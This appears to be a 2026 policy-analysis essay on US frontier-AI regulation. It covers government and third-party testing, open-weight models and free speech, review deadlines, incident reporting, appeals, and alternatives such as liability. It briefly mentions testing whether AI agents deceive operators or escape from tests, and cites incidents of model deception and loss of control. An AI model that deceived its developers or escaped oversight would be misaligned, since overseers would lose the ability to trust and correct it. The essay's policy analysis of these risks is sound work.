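A mixture of government and third-party testing may work best in the long run. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed continuous testing by both. An aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test whether models help with weapons, while private testers might check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from tests (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

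### Open-weight and foreign developers

If a rule covers open-weight models, a rival can't give away what a careful developer is holding back. But the rule has to apply before a model's weights are published. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order would come too late for weights that had already been published. The law firm Paul Weiss also noted this limit after the June action against Fable and Mythos.

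The test would also have to differ between hosted and open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic would both judge a model together with its safeguards. That makes sense for a hosted model, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so a tester should examine an open-weight model without them. The same model might then pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. Open-weight developers would bear a heavier burden, but the difference would reflect the danger of releasing a model whose safeguards can be removed.

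The public would also lose something. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argued that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable, and give Americans more control over the technology they use. The Commerce Department once accepted a similar argument. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that an American export rule let developers publish open weights without a licence because officials judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. The department abandoned the rule in May 2025.

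Duties after release will be hard to equalise, even under a law that covers open weights. A developer can't watch for misuse on computers it doesn't run, so it will have few incidents to report. Khan considers this a gap in OpenAI's plan.

Anthropic's framework has another gap, which could hurt Anthropic. By the revenue figures given earlier, Z.ai and Moonshot, two of Anthropic's strongest open-weight rivals, each earn less than $500 million a year. Each would be exempt from rules that apply to Anthropic unless it spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capability may make sense later, but this would close the gap only if it applied to developers of any size.

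American officials can influence a developer that publishes weights from abroad mainly through the companies that host its models or sell products built on them. OpenAI proposes keeping unevaluated frontier systems off federal computers and out of purchases for sensitive government work. Congress could go further and require American cloud companies to host only evaluated models.

Rules of this kind would protect a careful developer's sales better than they would protect the public. A bank would hesitate to rely on a model that its cloud supplier can't host, while a criminal could still download the weights from a foreign website. American companies would also lose access to some cheap models. The rules wouldn't necessarily change what foreign developers publish, either. Just Security observes that Chinese firms have kept releasing models despite American export restrictions.

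#### Would the courts allow it?

A ban on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If courts protected published weights but let the government restrict hosted services, they would create an exemption like the one reportedly in the White House's framework.

The best-known precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who needed the State Department's permission to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A federal appeals court ruled that source code was protected speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling is not binding.

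Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that the First Amendment doesn't generally protect distributing weights, because they are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't read and they serve mainly as instructions to a machine. There may be exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, though it probably protects the algorithms people write to train a model.

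The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Barthold's *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that it also protects what models produce, because the public has a right to receive information and developers have a right to make editorial choices in training. If courts accepted Barthold's argument, they could also strike down rules that require gates on hosted models.

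The Supreme Court has not settled either question. Rozenshtein's position on weights seems stronger, because the precedents depend on whether people use code to communicate. Even source code gets only limited protection. Another appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment applies and to write rules that would survive a challenge under it. Courts allow some licensing systems that restrict speech if officials follow clear standards, decide promptly, accept judicial review and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. If a court thought a safety test targeted the content of speech, the government would also have to show that the test was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A fixed deadline, published criteria and a right of appeal would therefore make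 a rule easier to defend in court and fairer to developers. The White House's secret framework would do badly by these standards if it became compulsory.

### Deadlines and release by default

A fixed deadline limits how much of its lead a developer can lose to a review and lets the developer plan its launch. Allowing release if the reviewer hasn't decided by then makes the deadline binding, as in merger review.

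Under release by default, some models will go untested. If CAISI can finish 10 evaluations a year and developers submit 14, four models a year would reach the public without a finished evaluation. Without release by default, the queue would grow by four models every year, and each developer would wait longer than the last. Khan objects that OpenAI's version of the rule binds developers least when the tester is most overloaded.

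A less responsible developer could also exploit the deadline by answering the tester's questions slowly until time ran out. Starting the clock only when the tester has the access it needs would prevent this, though someone would have to settle disputes about when that happened. Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic release. With a 30-day deadline and one 15-day extension, a developer would still know that it would wait no more than 45 days.

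The default could also depend on the kind of release. The case for requiring a finished test is much stronger for open weights, because nobody can recall them.

### Credit for a developer's own gate

If a government waiting period ran at the same time as a developer's own gate, a careful developer would not have to wait twice. In the earlier worked example, this was worth $40 million to the careful developer.

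None of the three plans clearly spreads the burden more evenly. Third Way's comes closest because its tiered release would make every developer give trusted defenders access first. If the review ran during that stage, a less responsible developer would have to gate its model for as long as a careful one. OpenAI's plan would let companies share a model with outside testers before or during CAISI's review but doesn't mention sharing it with customers. Anthropic's framework helps a little by requiring a detailed report on a model only when the developer opens it to general access, so a developer with a gated model would not have to reveal its abilities to rivals.

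Counting the gated period creates a security risk because partners would be using the model before officials had finished testing it. Someone might steal or leak it before the government knew how dangerous it was. The developer should at least have to give the government access on the same day as its first partner.

Lawmakers would also have to define a gate, or companies would claim credit for ordinary trials with a few friendly customers. A reasonable definition might require companies to vet users and monitor what they do. The model can also change during the gated period, as it did between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, so gated time should probably count only if the public version is no more capable than the gated one. OpenAI has proposed clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, which could settle most such cases.

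### Protection for prompt disclosure

If reporting an incident costs a developer $20 million and concealment has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty for concealment must exceed $200 million to make reporting worthwhile. If the chance of discovery rises to 40%, that threshold falls to $50 million. If the cost of reporting is also halved, it falls to $25 million.

Anthropic's framework would give developers more reason to report incidents. Its whistleblower protections would make incidents harder to conceal, and its fines, which grow with worldwide revenue and repeated violations, would make concealment more expensive. It would also keep incident reports out of public records, which would make reporting less damaging to the developer.

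But the framework defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception counts only if a model uses it against its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The false visa applications and most of the summer's break-ins would probably fall outside this definition, so a developer could legally leave them unreported. A broader definition would cover more incidents but be harder to write. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

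Protection would go too far if a prompt report excused the conduct it described, because a reckless developer could then escape liability by reporting promptly. OpenAI opposes blanket immunity, and Anthropic doesn't want compliance with a federal law to shield a company from state liability. A narrower rule could stop regulators from fining a company on the basis of its own prompt report but still let victims sue. Officials would lose some easy cases but hear about incidents they might otherwise never discover.

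### Published criteria and appeal

Secret standards favour developers with access to officials, while published guidance seems to have sped up medical device approvals. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Dario Amodei called for compulsory third-party testing on 10 June. The export controls on his company's models followed two days later. Sexton asks whether officials would have issued a similar order after a similar call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and argues that decisions based on relationships look politicised even when they aren't.

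Anthropic proposes limiting an agency to the four violations in its framework and requiring it to treat models with equivalent capabilities equally. In one version, the agency would have to sue to impose anything. For imminent dangers, it could act at once, but the measure would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. Senate negotiators have discussed something similar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that their draft would let the government block certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government should have.

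If officials publish a standard, developers can train their models to pass it. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing the procedure, the thresholds and the evidence they expect, while keeping the test questions secret. An appeal that takes three months cannot remedy a 12-day delay, and large companies can afford better lawyers. The fast court review in Anthropic's framework would make appeals more useful to a small developer with a single product.

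### The case against a mandatory gate

A compulsory gate shortens a developer's lead and requires testers, who are still very scarce. Liability, transparency and faster defence would avoid both problems.

Congress has considered several ways to strengthen liability. A House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senators were debating a "duty of care" that would require companies to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps.

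Liability doesn't delay a release beyond the developer's own gate. It can also penalise a failure to look for danger, if courts treat testing as part of reasonable care. But a careful developer's test results may later be used as evidence that it knew of a risk. Liability also works poorly against the rivals that escape other rules. A developer worth $1 billion that causes $20 billion of damage can pay at most a twentieth of it, and one with no American assets may pay nothing. Victims may struggle to trace an attack to an altered open-weight model. Above all, a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. The senators evidently doubt that a duty of care is enough, since the same draft would let the government block releases.

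Transparency rules are less burdensome, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that they are central to all three state laws. A developer that publishes its reports on time need not delay its launch. But a developer that does little testing has little to report, and developers largely choose what to redact. Khan would require reports to cover a fixed list of items and have a regulator keep the unredacted versions, which would make thin reports easier to spot.

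Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state laws but argues that AI is advancing too quickly for transparency alone to be enough. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups complained in a letter to Senate leaders that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes, and asked for mandatory independent audits.

Patching vulnerabilities faster treats developers most evenly, because a patched system is safer whichever model an attacker uses. Anthropic proposes funding the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports, each within a week. Its proposal would also set compulsory patching schedules for critical infrastructure and pay for engineers to help small hospitals and water companies. Taxpayers and infrastructure operators would bear most of the cost.

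These measures would take time, and defenders would still benefit from getting new models first. Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defence will win only if people deliberately give defenders advantages. Under Commey's head-start formula, faster patching could shorten gates. When defenders and attackers both need three months on average, a six-month gate succeeds 49% of the time. If defenders need only half as long, a three-month gate succeeds 63% of the time. The careful developer would then give up half as much time, and defenders would be better off.

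In biology, faster defence can't yet replace gated release for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, because much of that defence takes years to build. Anthropic's list of defences includes screening of DNA orders, surveillance for new diseases, stockpiles of respirators and factories that can switch quickly to new vaccines.
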